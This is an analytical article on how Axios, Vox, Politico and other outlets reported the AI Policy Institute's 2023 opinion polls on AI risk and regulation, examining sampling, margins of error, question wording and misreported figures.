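# How the press covered the AI Policy Institute's first polls in 2023

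## The AI Policy Institute and its 2023 polls

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) is an American think tank that polls voters about artificial intelligence and argues for stricter rules on it. In the second half of 2023, its first months in public, it ran or commissioned at least six national surveys. Axios, Vox and Politico each received some of the results before anyone else and presented AIPI's figures as evidence of what Americans think about AI.

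Daniel Colson, the institute's director, co-founded it in May 2023, according to Digital Future Daily (2023), a Politico newsletter. The institute went public on August 9 with a YouGov poll and a press release, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*. According to the biography at the end of the release, Colson had co-founded Reserve, which offers financial services in countries with high inflation, and CampusPA, a personal assistant company. He had also researched sociology, history, military theory and catastrophic risk, helped the writer Samo Burja with a manuscript called *Great Founder Theory*, and had several articles forthcoming on the military use of AI in Ukraine. The biography mentions no work in polling, and the institute hired YouGov, an established pollster, for its first two surveys.

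AI risk had been in the news for months by then. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, had published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in work on advanced AI. Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and more than 1,000 others signed it. Half a year later the work was "still charging ahead", according to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't*, though the public had grown more uneasy. In May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, issued a one-sentence statement, which AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) reprints: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, which the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) still notes on its homepage. Congress was also starting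 to discuss AI law. AIPI's launch release mentions proposals from Senators Chuck Schumer and Richard Blumenthal and Representatives Ted Lieu and Ken Buck. In October Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, spoke at the Senate's AI Insight Forum, according to the institute's *2023 Annual Report* (2025).

### What the polls were for

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) said openly in its launch release that it intended "to both gauge and shape public opinion". It wrote that no organization in the AI field did this, and that most people in the field were academics or had a vested interest in advancing the technology. AIPI would concentrate on preventing catastrophe and extinction rather than on jobs, which it said had been the focus of public debate.

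The steps of AIPI's plan can be inferred from the release. AIPI surveys a national sample of voters, then puts out a press release that leads with the most striking percentages and includes a quotation from Colson and links to the full tables. Journalists report the results, and politicians learn from the coverage that most voters want AI slowed down. This gives politicians a reason to support slowing it, and they come to regard AIPI as an expert because it has the polling data. AIPI wrote, "Politicians are incentivized to support AI slowdown policies", and described its mission as channeling how Americans feel in order to "pressure lawmakers to take action".

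The last step is the weakest, and AIPI partly conceded this in the same release, which called AI "less salient as a political issue than other topics". Salience is how much an issue matters to voters compared with other issues. A poll can show that 70% of people favor a rule without showing that any of them would change their vote over it. In September 2023, AI Impacts noted, drawing on Gallup, that fewer than 1% of Americans had named AI as the most important political issue that year. A senator who ignored AIPI's majorities therefore risked little at the time. News coverage could in principle raise AI's salience as well as report opinion, which is presumably what "shape" refers to.

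AIPI's "core mission" was to "demonstrate that the general public has valid concerns" about AI. An organization that sets out to demonstrate a conclusion has a motive to choose questions likely to support it and to lead its releases with the answers that do. That motive does not mean the percentages are wrong. *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a running list of American polls kept by the research group AI Impacts, labels AIPI a "pro-caution advocacy organization" but counts its July survey among the high-quality ones. AIPI also did not hide the motive from reporters. It reprinted the passages about shaping opinion and pressuring lawmakers in releases from September, November and December.

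AIPI's 2023 releases name no donor. An obvious candidate is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds a good deal of AI safety work through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but AIPI is not in the fund's grant list for the second half of that year (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). The list is not quite complete. It does include AI Impacts, which received money from both Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute. Longterm Wiki, a site that collects grant data, records a $142,000 grant from Tallinn to AIPI for 2024 (*General support of The AI Policy Institute*). In a later appeal for donations, the AI Policy Institute warned that it would have to cut back its polling if it could not close a funding gap. Philanthropy probably paid for the first polls too, but that is a guess based on evidence from later years.

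### The surveys

AIPI put out more press releases than it ran polls, which makes the polls easy to miscount. The July interviews produced the launch release and then a second one on policy proposals (AI Policy Institute, 2023), which AIPI had announced for August 11. The September interviews also produced at least two releases. The AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models, Support Regulatory Representation*, dated September 13, calls the poll AIPI's second. Its *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm* refers to a "third set of data", although the dates and the 1,118 voters are the same. AI Impacts also lists the September survey twice.

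AIPI also polled voters on President Biden's executive order on AI, conducting this survey itself through an online platform called Lucid. Its release, *Vast Majority of US voters of All Political Affiliations Support President Biden's Executive Order*, gives no interview dates, but AI Impacts places the survey in October. Quartz, which cited the poll in its report on the order, says Biden signed the order on October 30, so the interviews probably took place within a day or so of the signing. Quartz gave support for the order as 68%, while AIPI's release gives 69%.

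Two more polls followed in November. Derek Robertson reported the first in a Politico newsletter of November 29, *What people actually think about AI* (Robertson 2023). That same day, AIPI began interviewing for the second, about the firing and rehiring of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, which it published as *New Poll*. AIPI conducted the year's last survey on a single day, December 13, and asked mainly about the European Union's AI Act. *Poll*, the release for that survey, describes the 1,222 respondents as "U.S. adults" in one place and "voters" in another, though these are different populations.

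| Interviews (2023) | Sample | Conducted by | Published margin of error | Margin for a simple random sample of that size | First outlet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 18–21 | 1,001 voters | YouGov | ±3.3 | ±3.1 | Axios |
| September 2–6 | 1,118 voters | YouGov | ±3.2 | ±2.9 | Vox, for a question on superintelligence |
| October, days not given | 1,132 registered voters | AIPI, on Lucid | ±3.8 | ±2.9 | None known |
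| November 20–21 | Nearly 1,300 respondents | Web panel, firm not named | ±4.3 | ±2.7 | Politico |
| November 29–30 | 1,238 registered voters | Online, firm not named | ±3.9 | ±2.8 | None known |
| December 13 | 1,222 adults or voters | Firm not named | ±4.2 | ±2.8 | None known |

The fifth column is calculated from the sample sizes. In the Vox row, "superintelligence" means AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work.

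### Web panels, weights and margins of error

A web panel is a pool of people who have agreed to take online surveys, usually for small rewards. Because they volunteer, they are not a random sample of the country, and the pollster has to correct for that. YouGov does part of the correcting when it picks respondents from its opt-in panel. It draws a random set of people from a large, trustworthy dataset about the population, then looks in its panel for members who resemble them in age, sex, race, education and other traits. YouGov's *AI Technologies* (2023), one of the company's own surveys from that August, calls this method "sample matching". Lucid, by contrast, is a marketplace where a researcher can buy responses from many panels at once.

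Pollsters make the rest of the correction after the interviews, by weighting the answers. Suppose people without a college degree make up 60% of voters but only 40% of those who answered. The pollster counts each of them as one and a half people, and each graduate as less than one. To balance several traits together, pollsters often use raking, which adjusts for one trait, then the next, and repeats the cycle until all of them match. Public First (2023) raked an American poll on AI that March by age and gender, race, education and state. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), a later set of tables, shows AIPI's own choices: gender, race, education, age, vote in the last presidential election, and whether the respondent passed attention checks. Weighting can balance only the traits on such a list, so if people who join survey panels are more at ease with computers than their neighbors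 of the same age and schooling, or more suspicious of tech companies, the weighted result will be off by some unknown amount.

The margin of error covers only the chance variation that comes from drawing a sample. For a simple random sample of n people, the usual 95% margin on a percentage p is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which is largest when p is one half. With 1,001 people, that is 3.1 points. AIPI's published margins are all larger than the formula gives, and the gap widens after September. The sample Politico reported on was the largest of the six, but it had the widest margin. The likely explanation is weighting. When some respondents count for several people and others for a fraction of one, the result depends heavily on a few individuals, and a careful pollster widens the margin to allow for it. If AIPI's margins are 95% margins adjusted in this way (the releases do not give the method),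 the nearly 1,300 interviews of November 20–21 were about as precise as a random sample of 520, and the 1,001 in July were about as precise as one of 880. The later samples therefore probably needed much more correction than the ones YouGov supplied, and a reader who judged the polls' precision by sample size would have ranked them in the wrong order.

The margin-of-error formula strictly applies only to randomly selected samples. In October 2023, the AP-NORC Center, a joint venture of the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, polled 1,017 adults about AI and elections using a panel that NORC recruits by random selection. AP-NORC's *There Is Bipartisan Concern About the Use of AI* (2023) reports a margin of 4.1 points, wider than the one on AIPI's July poll. But AP-NORC's margin is based on a known chance of selection, while the margin on an opt-in poll assumes that matching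 and weighting have made the volunteers behave like a random sample.

The margin of error also doesn't account for question wording, which can matter more than everything above. In early April 2023, YouGov showed people a message in favor of a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, then asked whether they supported one, and 69% did. About a week later it asked again with modified questions, and support was 58%. AI Impacts lists both figures. The 11-point difference is more than three times the margin on a typical sample of 1,000. AIPI often gave respondents short arguments before a question, so the text of the question matters as much as the percentage. It also sometimes simplified its questions. In a note under the release of its September poll on open-source AI, AIPI explained that it had left out model "weights", the learned numbers that make a model work, because it thought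 few respondents would know the term.

AIPI's releases link to both toplines, which list the questions with the overall percentage for each answer, and crosstabs, which break the answers down by group. The crosstabs need more caution because the groups are small. Of the 1,007 likely voters in the 2026 tables, 55 were Hispanic, and a random sample of 55 has a margin of error of about 13 points before adjusting for weighting. AIPI's toplines can also include "net support", the percentage in favor minus the percentage against. For example, in the toplines for the AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Survey*, dated May 3 of an unstated year, 50% agreed that stopping or greatly slowing AI progress would be good and 33% disagreed, for a net of 16 after rounding. The published margin of error of 4.9 points applies to a single percentage, and the margin for the net figure is closer to 9 points.

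### Exclusives

In an exclusive, a source gives one outlet its material before anyone else. The outlet gets a story its rivals do not have and can say so in the headline, as both Axios and Politico did. The source gets near-certain coverage in a publication it chooses, on roughly the day it wants. This was very useful to an unknown think tank. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) ran on the day AIPI launched, and Politico's newsletter went out the day before the general release of the November results. The drawback is that no other newsroom has the tables yet, so the first account of a poll is unlikely to face a competing one, and later writers may simply copy its figures.

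The word refers only to timing. Axios did not design or pay for the AIPI poll. It had its own poll that same week, a survey of 2,203 people with the pollster Morning Consult, which AI Impacts dates to August 13.

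## How the July 2023 survey became a news story

Axios published its article on Wednesday, August 9, under the headline "Exclusive poll: Americans distrust AI giants". The headline was based on the finding that 82% of voters did not trust tech executives to regulate AI. Axios also reported that 56% supported a federal agency to regulate it, while 14% did not, and that 62% felt concerned about AI, while 21% felt excited. Voters preferred slowing AI development to speeding it up by 72% to 8%. Most (86%) believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event, and three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans believed it could eventually threaten the existence of the human race.

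The short Axios article also cited other surveys. In a February study of 17 countries by the accounting firm KPMG, 71% of people thought AI needed regulation. Axios cautioned that people can want regulation without trusting their government to get it right. KPMG had found that 49% of Americans were confident in their government's ability to regulate AI, compared with 86% of people in China and 70% in India. Axios also cited an annual survey by Edelman, a public relations firm, which found that Americans still had net positive views of tech, although their trust had fallen in recent years. Edelman's survey is better evidence than AIPI's poll for what Axios called "slowly eroding trust in tech companies", because AIPI had no earlier poll for comparison.

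The headline holds up well. AIPI asked people whether they agreed that tech executives "can't be trusted to self-regulate the AI industry", and some respondents will agree with almost any statement. But when Ipsos asked in June whether people trusted the companies developing AI to do so responsibly, 83% did not, according to AI Impacts. In the same survey, 72% did not trust the federal government to regulate AI, so the Ipsos results would have supported nearly the same headline about the government.

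The 82% was weaker evidence for Axios's claim that voters prefer federal regulation to self-regulation. AIPI had asked about that choice separately, after giving respondents brief arguments, and 57% chose government regulation while 18% chose self-regulation by the industry. That is still a large majority, but 25 points smaller than the 82%.

### The other reports

The exclusive did not last long. The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* and the Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more ‘concerned’ than ‘excited’ about artificial intelligence development* both describe the poll as released that Wednesday. Both reporters seem to have looked at AIPI's tables as well as its press release, because they included figures that are not in the release. The Hill reported that 16% of voters were "totally neutral" about AI, and the Examiner reported that 13% trusted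 tech executives and 7% thought an accidental catastrophe unlikely. On slowing AI down, The Hill gave the 72% and left out the 8%, while the Examiner gave the split as 82% to 8%.

Later reports mostly repeated the same few numbers. ZDNet's article included the 56%, 62%, 82% and 86% figures, according to an August 23 summary by the International Association of Privacy Professionals. The market research firm EMARKETER charted the question about excitement and concern in *Are US Voters Excited or Concerned About the Growth of AI?* (2023) and noted that the results were weighted by gender, age, race, education and region. *Public calls for AI regulation in new survey* (2023), from the trade site Tech Newsday, wrongly reported that 18% of respondents would trust tech leaders to control AI, when the figure was 13%. The writer probably subtracted 82 from 100, which counts everyone who was unsure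 as trusting.

Of the three outlets that reported on launch day, only Axios told readers AIPI's position on AI. In the last sentence of its report, after all the results, it described the institute as one that "favors a cautious approach to AI deployment". The Hill called AIPI a think tank aimed at measuring public opinion and providing policy expertise, and the Examiner called it "AI-focused". AIPI's position was easy to find, since it had written in the release that it would "advocate for a cautious approach".

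### Colson's quotation and the second release

Axios quoted Colson in its last sentence, writing that he "told Axios" that Americans were "wary about the next stages of AI" and wanted policymakers "to step in to develop it responsibly". His statement in the press release begins with the same sentence, preceded by "The data is clear". The Hill printed the longer version and credited the release. The Washington Examiner wrote only that Colson "said" it. "Told" may be accurate in a narrow sense, because AIPI gave Axios the poll early and could have sent the quotation with it. Still, most readers would assume that Colson was answering a reporter's question, and the article has nothing else from him to suggest an interview.

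The Hill was more open about its source, but it also gave Colson more space. It reprinted his claim of "a broad consensus among Americans" on the role of policymakers and his statement that the country needed an organization to provide polling and research on AI, which is what AIPI had just launched to do.

AIPI kept the survey's policy questions for its second release, due on August 11 (the Examiner gave the date as August 10). It reported that 76% of voters wanted AI-generated images to carry proof that a computer had made them. It also found that 65% wanted companies to demonstrate that advanced models were safe before releasing them, 64% supported a package of licenses, safety evaluations and independent audits, and 60% wanted military AI to be regulated internationally, like nuclear weapons. According to AI Impacts, respondents read brief arguments before answering each of these questions.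 AIPI didn't mention the arguments in the release.

The list gives an exact percentage for every proposal except a legally mandated pause on AI research. AIPI wrote that "about half of voters" supported the pause, including Republicans by two to one, and that about a quarter opposed it. AI Impacts gives the figures as 49% for and 25% against. A two-to-one lead is a good result for such a drastic measure, but 49% isn't a majority, and it would have looked odd under an opening line about a majority of voters supporting government policies on AI.

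Holding these questions back gave AIPI a second chance at coverage, but the first stories therefore reported the general wish to slow AI down without the most concrete proposal for doing so. The second release seems to have had less reach. A week after it came out, DailyAI's *The public would prefer slower AI development, poll reveals* (2023) listed only findings from the first release, on August 9.

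### 72% to 8%

DailyAI took its headline from the figure with the biggest problem. AIPI's first release reports 72% for slowing AI development and 8% for speeding it up, but AI Impacts, which went through the survey question by question, found no question with both results. It lists two similar questions. In the first, after reading brief arguments, 82% chose "We should go slowly and deliberately" and 8% chose "We should speed up development". In the second, 72% wanted to "slow down the development and deployment" of AI and 12% wanted to develop and deploy it more quickly.

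Someone at AIPI probably combined the 72% from the second question with the 8% from the first. The release's subheading says that 72% want to slow AI "development and usage", which closely matches the second question. The Examiner's reporter, who had the tables, printed 82% to 8%. AIPI's homepage now repeats the sentence from the 2023 release almost word for word, but with 82% instead of 72%. Sources disagree on whether 12% or 15% opposed slowing down on the second question, with the 15% appearing in later commentary on the poll, but both figures are higher than 8%.

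The mistake doesn't look deliberate. If AIPI had wanted the most lopsided result, it could have used the true 82% to 8%, a ratio of ten to one, instead of the published pair, which is nine to one. But the correct ratio for the plainer question was six to one, or about five to one if the 15% is right. Axios and DailyAI repeated the published pair, and Vox later used the 72% too. The Examiner had the better numbers but didn't mention that they differed from the release.

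The correction on AIPI's homepage says the 82% "prefer slowing down the development of AI", but the answer they chose was to "go slowly and deliberately". Someone who thought AI companies were already being careful enough in July 2023 could have picked that answer without wanting them to slow down.

### Catastrophe and extinction

The 86% who believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event include everyone who gave one of three answers: 28% thought it extremely likely, 25% very likely and 33% somewhat likely. Another 7% said it was not at all likely. AIPI's summary is fair, and even a little cautious, since a person who thinks something is somewhat likely believes it could happen. But "somewhat likely" was the most common answer, and without it the total drops to 53%.

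The release also gives two different figures for this question, 83% in the subheading and 86% in the list of findings. Rounding can't explain the difference, because each of the three percentages could be off by at most half a point, which puts the true total between 84.5% and 87.5%. The news reports used 86%. AIPI's homepage still has 83%, so the institute seems to have fixed one error from the launch release and kept the other.

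The 76% figure on human extinction has a more serious problem. AI Impacts records that the question asked how concerned people were about a threat to the existence of the human race, and 24% were extremely concerned, 19% very concerned, 33% somewhat concerned and 18% not at all concerned. AIPI added the first three figures and reported that 76% "believe" AI could eventually pose such a threat. But people can be concerned about something they don't expect to happen, as when they buy fire insurance. Axios kept "believe", and The Hill wrote that voters "thought" it. The Examiner again stayed closer to the tables, reporting that 76% "expressed worry". By the next day, a newsletter, The AI Daily Brief, had stated the result flatly in the title *76% of Americans Think AI Could Cause Human Extinction* (2023).

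The choice of answers also matters a lot. In two polls that April, YouGov found that 46% of Americans were concerned about AI causing human extinction. Three months later, AIPI's figure was 30 points higher, though YouGov did the interviews for that poll too. AIPI surveyed voters and YouGov surveyed adults or citizens, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Three of the four answers AI Impacts lists for the AIPI question count as concern. The third answer in a May Fox News poll about AI in general was "not very" concerned, while AIPI's was "somewhat". In the Fox poll, 34% chose the third answer and counted as unconcerned, while in AIPI's poll 33% chose it and counted as concerned. The questions were different, so the match is partly luck, but it shows how a third of the public can be counted as either concerned or unconcerned.

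Questions about probability give even lower numbers. The think tank Rethink Priorities estimated in April that 22% of the population thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years. In September, AI Impacts called survey results on extinction risk "striking but misleading" because the median estimate was 1% in one poll and 15% in another.

AIPI's respondents also agreed, by 70% to 11%, with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. YouGov had found 55% agreement with the same statement in June, and Rethink Priorities found 59%. If AI Impacts lists AIPI's questions in the order they were asked, respondents had already answered one about an accidental catastrophe and one about a threat to the human race, which might have made them more likely to agree.

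### Other ways of asking about pace

The 72% is open to the objection that AIPI, which wanted AI to slow down, wrote the question. One commenter in an online discussion of the poll thought the longer questions, some of them several paragraphs, leaned toward caution. But the commenter also pointed out that plenty of short questions didn't have this problem, and doubted that any rewording could reverse the result. Other pollsters also asked about the pace of AI in 2023, so the 72% can be checked against their results.

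| Poll (2023) | Question | For slowing, pausing or caution | Against | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July | "Go slowly and deliberately" or "speed up", after brief arguments | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| AIPI, July | Slow down AI, or develop and deploy it more quickly | 72% | 12% | 16% |
| AIPI, July | Would it be good if AI progress stopped or slowed significantly? | 62% | 26% | 12% |
| AIPI, July | A legally enforced pause on advanced AI research | 49% | 25% | 26% |
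| Ipsos, April | Is unchecked AI the bigger risk, or regulation that slows it? | 75% | 21% | 4% |
| Data for Progress, March | Agreement with a message for slowing or one against it | 56% | 35% | 9% |
| Rethink Priorities, April | A pause on AI research, after messages for and against | 51% | 25% | 24% |
| Public First, March | Slow down, keep the same pace or accelerate | 33% | 11% | 39% same pace, 16% don't know |

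The last column is the remainder after the other two columns, except for Public First, which reported its figures separately. AI Impacts cautions that Data for Progress, Rethink Priorities and Public First may have agendas too.

Slowing down has more support than speeding up in every row, so the commenter was right about that. But the size of the lead depends heavily on the question, even among AIPI's own 1,001 respondents, 82% of whom favored going slowly while 49% favored a legal pause in the same questionnaire. The pause result is close to that of Rethink Priorities, which thought its "somewhat more neutral framing" might explain why it found less support than YouGov had.

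Public First's poll is the biggest challenge to the AIPI figure. The firm asked 2,052 adults what should happen given AI's potential risks and benefits, and let them choose the current pace. Half wanted AI to develop at the same pace (39%) or faster (11%), and 33% wanted it slower. On AIPI's second question, only 16% gave neither of the two main answers, so either there were few people content with the current pace or most of them picked a side. If everyone in Public First's "same pace" group had chosen slowing down instead, the result would have been 72% to 11%, almost exactly what AIPI got.

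That near-perfect match is probably a coincidence. Public First finished interviewing on March 19, days before the Future of Life Institute published its letter asking for a pause, and the four months of alarming news that followed could well have moved some people toward slowing down. But the share who wanted AI to go faster was similar in both polls, at 8% and 12% in AIPI's and 11% in Public First's. Few Americans wanted to speed AI up, however the question was worded, but the claim that a large majority wanted it slowed down depends a good deal on the question offering no middle answer.

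The agreement between parties also looks weaker in Public First's results, where 43% of Republicans but only 29% of Democrats wanted to slow AI down. AIPI's first release gave party figures on the threat to humanity and support for a federal agency, but not on pace. AIPI has since looked into the wording problem for its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026). It tested whether voters' preferences held when it changed how it asked, and it published the full text of every question.

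Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the July results appeared to show "a divergence between elite opinion and popular opinion". DailyAI quoted him but wrongly called him the company's chief executive. The divergence was less clear on extinction risk, since the actual chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed the same statement that 70% of AIPI's respondents agreed with. The pace of AI development is a better example. DailyAI contrasted the 72% who wanted to slow it down with Brad Smith of Microsoft, who had warned that a pause might let countries like China take the lead. But Smith was defending the current pace, and respondents who shared his view are hard to find in AIPI's poll, though they were the largest group in Public First's.

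## Sigal Samuel's two Vox articles

Vox published the 72% figure on August 18, nine days after Axios, in an article by Sigal Samuel titled "What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI". Samuel wrote for Future Perfect, Vox's section about how to do the most good, and had earlier been religion editor at The Atlantic. Her second article, "AI that's smarter than humans? Americans say a firm 'no thank you'", appeared on September 19 and reported a result that AIPI had shared with Vox first. In both articles, she used the polls to support a position she had held since the spring.

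### Samuel's earlier case for slowing AI

That March, Samuel (2023) had asked in *The case for slowing down AI* why the tech industry treated slowing down as almost taboo. She wrote that nobody had created catastrophic AI yet, so people could still decide against it: "We could just ... not build the doom machine." She also offered the milder option of going more slowly.

In most of *The case for slowing down AI*, Samuel answered three objections. Technologists had told her that progress is inevitable, and she replied that people have held back other technologies, such as human cloning. The second objection was the fear of losing a race with China. She answered that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, with no single finish line, and that China might regulate it more tightly than the US. The last was that researchers need more advanced AI to learn how to make it safe. She thought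 they already had plenty of systems they didn't understand. Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, supplied several of these replies. Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, told Samuel that gradual progress would be like flattening the curve of Covid cases. HOLO's *Safety First! Sigal Samuel Argues for Slowing Down the AI Arms Race* quoted Samuel's explanation of the comparison.

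Samuel argued that companies care about their reputations, so a "broad public consensus" that some AI work was unhelpful or too fast could change what they did. She had no evidence of such a consensus in March, but in August AIPI offered her some from its polls.

### The first article

Samuel began by recalling her March article and how unpopular the idea of slowing AI had been then, especially in the tech industry. She cited two executives who opposed it. Sam Altman of OpenAI had told The Atlantic that Americans would be foolish to slow his company, since people in a democracy should prefer its progress to that of authoritarian governments. Brad Smith of Microsoft had said that the US couldn't risk slowing down in case China raced ahead. She contrasted these views with the 72% of voters who wanted to slow AI and the 8% who wanted to speed it up, though AIPI had probably combined those figures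 from two questions by mistake. Vocal's *Popular assessment on AI. Most Americans want slow down*, a copy of the article so clumsily reworded that Anthropic's name is unrecognizable, follows the same order.

The 72% shows that Altman and Smith were out of step with voters, but it isn't evidence against their argument about what rivals would do if American companies slowed down. Samuel had answered that argument herself in March. The July question, as AI Impacts summarizes it, mentioned no other country, so some of the 72% might have answered differently if it had. AIPI asked about this in its next survey, and Samuel used the results in September.

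Samuel described the July sample in detail. According to Vocal, 42% of respondents aligned themselves with Donald Trump and 47% with Joe Biden, and most had no college degree. She found the racial breakdown (73% white, 12% Black and 7% Hispanic) a little less representative. It may have been more representative than she thought, because AIPI was surveying voters, who are whiter than the American population as a whole. She also quoted Jack Clark's remark about elite and popular opinion, and seems to have called him Anthropic's chief executive. DailyAI made the same mistake that day, so one article may have drawn on the other.

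Samuel then urged policymakers to act on the polls, arguing that knowing what their constituents wanted could embolden them to pass stricter rules. She wrote that AI could do serious harm, for example by spreading disinformation in elections, and that Washington's job was to protect voters rather than unelected tech executives. AIPI planned to use its polls in much the same way.

The second half of the article starts with the 82% who didn't trust tech executives to regulate AI. Samuel asked Sarah Myers West about this. West is managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research center that studies the power of tech companies, and she thought the distrust was justified. "I think people have learned from the past decade of tech-enabled crises," she said, in a passage that the institute reposted as *What normal Americans, not AI companies, want for AI*. Samuel gave the example of the social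 media company Meta, which had said for years that it welcomed regulation but kept doing harm because it wouldn't change its business model. OpenAI also said it wanted regulation, while lobbying the European Union to weaken its AI rules.

When OpenAI asked for regulation, West said, "There's always a qualifier." The company wanted rules for artificial general intelligence (AGI), or for models above some threshold, which left out everything it was already selling. The AI Now Institute had just published a framework called "Zero Trust AI Governance", a name apparently borrowed from computer security, where "zero trust" means that no user or device on a network is trusted by default. Samuel described it as a call for lawmakers to take matters into their own hands. She and West closed by warning against treating progress in technology as progress for society, as people had done with social media.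 West said, "I'm not convinced that AI is associated with progress in every instance."

West's point about qualifiers is in tension with AIPI's agenda, because AIPI was mainly worried about catastrophe and extinction from future systems. Like OpenAI's proposals, a rule aimed only at superintelligence would leave current products alone. The two groups did share some policies, since AIPI also supported audits and legal liability, which could apply to existing products. But the first article gave readers little sign that West and AIPI had different priorities. A month later, Samuel wrote about the kind of AGI rule that West had warned could be a distraction.

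### The second article

Samuel opened the September article with the finding that 63% of voters wanted regulation to aim at preventing superintelligence. She then turned to OpenAI, which openly says it is trying to build AGI for the benefit of humanity. She argued that a few chief executives had made that decision for everyone, and that the public debate was mostly about how to control a superhuman AI, even though people had never agreed to build one. Multiplatform.ai's *A recent poll reveals*, another reworded copy, keeps the outline of her argument.

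She blamed "solutionism", the belief that technology can solve humanity's deepest problems, and traced it to the Middle Ages, when people began to see technology as a route to salvation. The profit motive and rivalry with other countries had strengthened it in modern America. Mind Matters' *New Poll Says Most People Don't Want "Super AI"* (2023) reprints her passage weighing the promises against the harms. Enthusiasts expected AGI to cure diseases, improve clean energy and raise productivity, and thought the US should get it before China did. But Americans had learned from social media to doubt "the idea that tech progress is positive by default", and Altman himself was warning that AGI could cause mass unemployment and upend the economy.

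AIPI also used the poll to test the argument about rivals, asking in several ways whether it was better for "us" to have AGI than "them". Samuel reported that most respondents rejected the argument every time. This is better evidence against Altman and Smith than the July figure, because a result that holds across several wordings is less likely to be a product of one of them.

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist, told readers that AGI was a political choice rather than an inevitable development, and Samuel's main argument was that a choice of that size needed democratic consent. She answered the objection that inventors have never asked for permission, and that nobody voted on the printing press or the telegraph. People at the time had no practical way to consult everyone, she replied, and a technology able to change the course of civilization calls for more consultation. She cited the Nuclear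 Nonproliferation Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty as signs that countries can make such decisions together. She ended with a Roman maxim, "What touches all should be decided by all," which Samuel (2024) repeated. The later article also addressed the objection that people have already consented to AI by using it.

Samuel did limit the voters' role to setting the direction; they didn't have to work out the policy. That division is sensible, since someone with no technical knowledge can still have a view on whether companies should build a machine smarter than any person. It also suits polls, which are much better for measuring broad preferences than for designing laws.

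But a poll can't fully satisfy the maxim. The 1,118 respondents were American voters, and AGI would affect everyone else too. Governments agreed to the treaties she cited without asking the public directly. The 63% isn't really evidence for the principle either, because people would have the same right to be consulted if most of them wanted superintelligence. The figure does show that the companies couldn't assume they had the public's consent.

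### "Delaying" or "preventing"

The meaning of the 63% depends on whether the question was about delaying superintelligence or preventing it. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* gives the fullest account of the question. It gives the survey question as "whether regulation should have the goal of delaying super intelligence", then reports that 63% agreed that regulation should aim to actively prevent it, 16% disagreed and 21% didn't know. The headline goes further, to preventing superintelligent AI "from ever being achieved".

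The quoted phrase reads like a label from a table rather than a survey question. The answer options may have said "prevent" even though the label said "delaying", in which case Samuel's version was fair. If respondents saw only "delaying", her version turned support for more time into opposition to the whole project. The difference is large in practice. Cotra, the Open Philanthropy analyst in Samuel's March article, could have supported delay without supporting permanent prevention, because she wanted to halt work on more powerful AI for five to ten years, study the existing systems, and then move forward a little.

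In a March 2023 Public First poll, 24% thought banning new AI research was a good idea and 48% thought it was a bad one, according to AI Impacts. That ban would have been much broader than a rule on superintelligence, so this result doesn't contradict the one on superintelligence. Still, AI Impacts concluded from that year's surveys that most Americans supported a pause on some AI development but not a ban on AI.

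Newer surveys have separated the options. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% of Americans think nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. The title of the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025) joins two different policies with "or", and the institute told policymakers and companies to "advance cautiously". In the AI Policy Institute's 2026 survey, *The AI Safety Majority*, 82% said companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until certain conditions are met. Opinion may have changed since 2023, but that year's 63% probably included many people who would have accepted superintelligence under the right conditions.

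The September article also conflates superintelligence with AGI, as when Samuel wrote that AGI enthusiasts were promising a "coming superintelligence". The survey question was about superintelligence, but OpenAI's stated goal was AGI, which usually means AI that matches people across most mental tasks. A voter could accept that and still object to AI far more capable than people.

### The rest of the September survey

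The AI Policy Institute published most of the other results in its two September press releases. The second came out the same day as Samuel's article, but AIPI omitted the 63% figure from it, presumably to give Vox an exclusive. PC Gamer reports another poll question, about a bill in Congress to expand access to AI education, research and training.

| Question, September 2–6, 2023 | More popular answer | Less popular answer | Everyone else |
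|---|---|---|---|
| Should regulation aim to prevent (or delay) superintelligence? | Yes, 63% | No, 16% | 21% |
| Should powerful AI models be open source? | No, 47% | Yes, 23% | 30% |
| Is it better to err on the side of caution? | Yes, 71% | No, too much caution would cost benefits, 29% | 0% |
| Why do some AI companies call for strict safety controls? | For the public good, 68% | Self-interest, 31% | 1% |
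| Should AI companies be liable for harm? | Yes, 73% | No, 11% | 16% |
| Should political ads disclose their use of AI? | Yes, 77% | No, 10% | 13% |
| Should the government create a body to audit AI? | Yes, 64% | No, 14% | 22% |
| Which matters more, keeping AI from bad actors or giving everyone its benefits? | Bad actors, 65% | Benefits, 22% | 13% |
| Which threats should come first? | Powerful unknown ones, 46% | Weaker known ones, 22% | 32% |
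| Should Chinese companies lose access to US cloud computing? | Yes, 73% | No, 9% | 18% |
| Should Congress expand access to AI education, research and training? | Yes, 55% | No, 24% | 21% |

The questions in the table are paraphrases, and the last column is the remainder.

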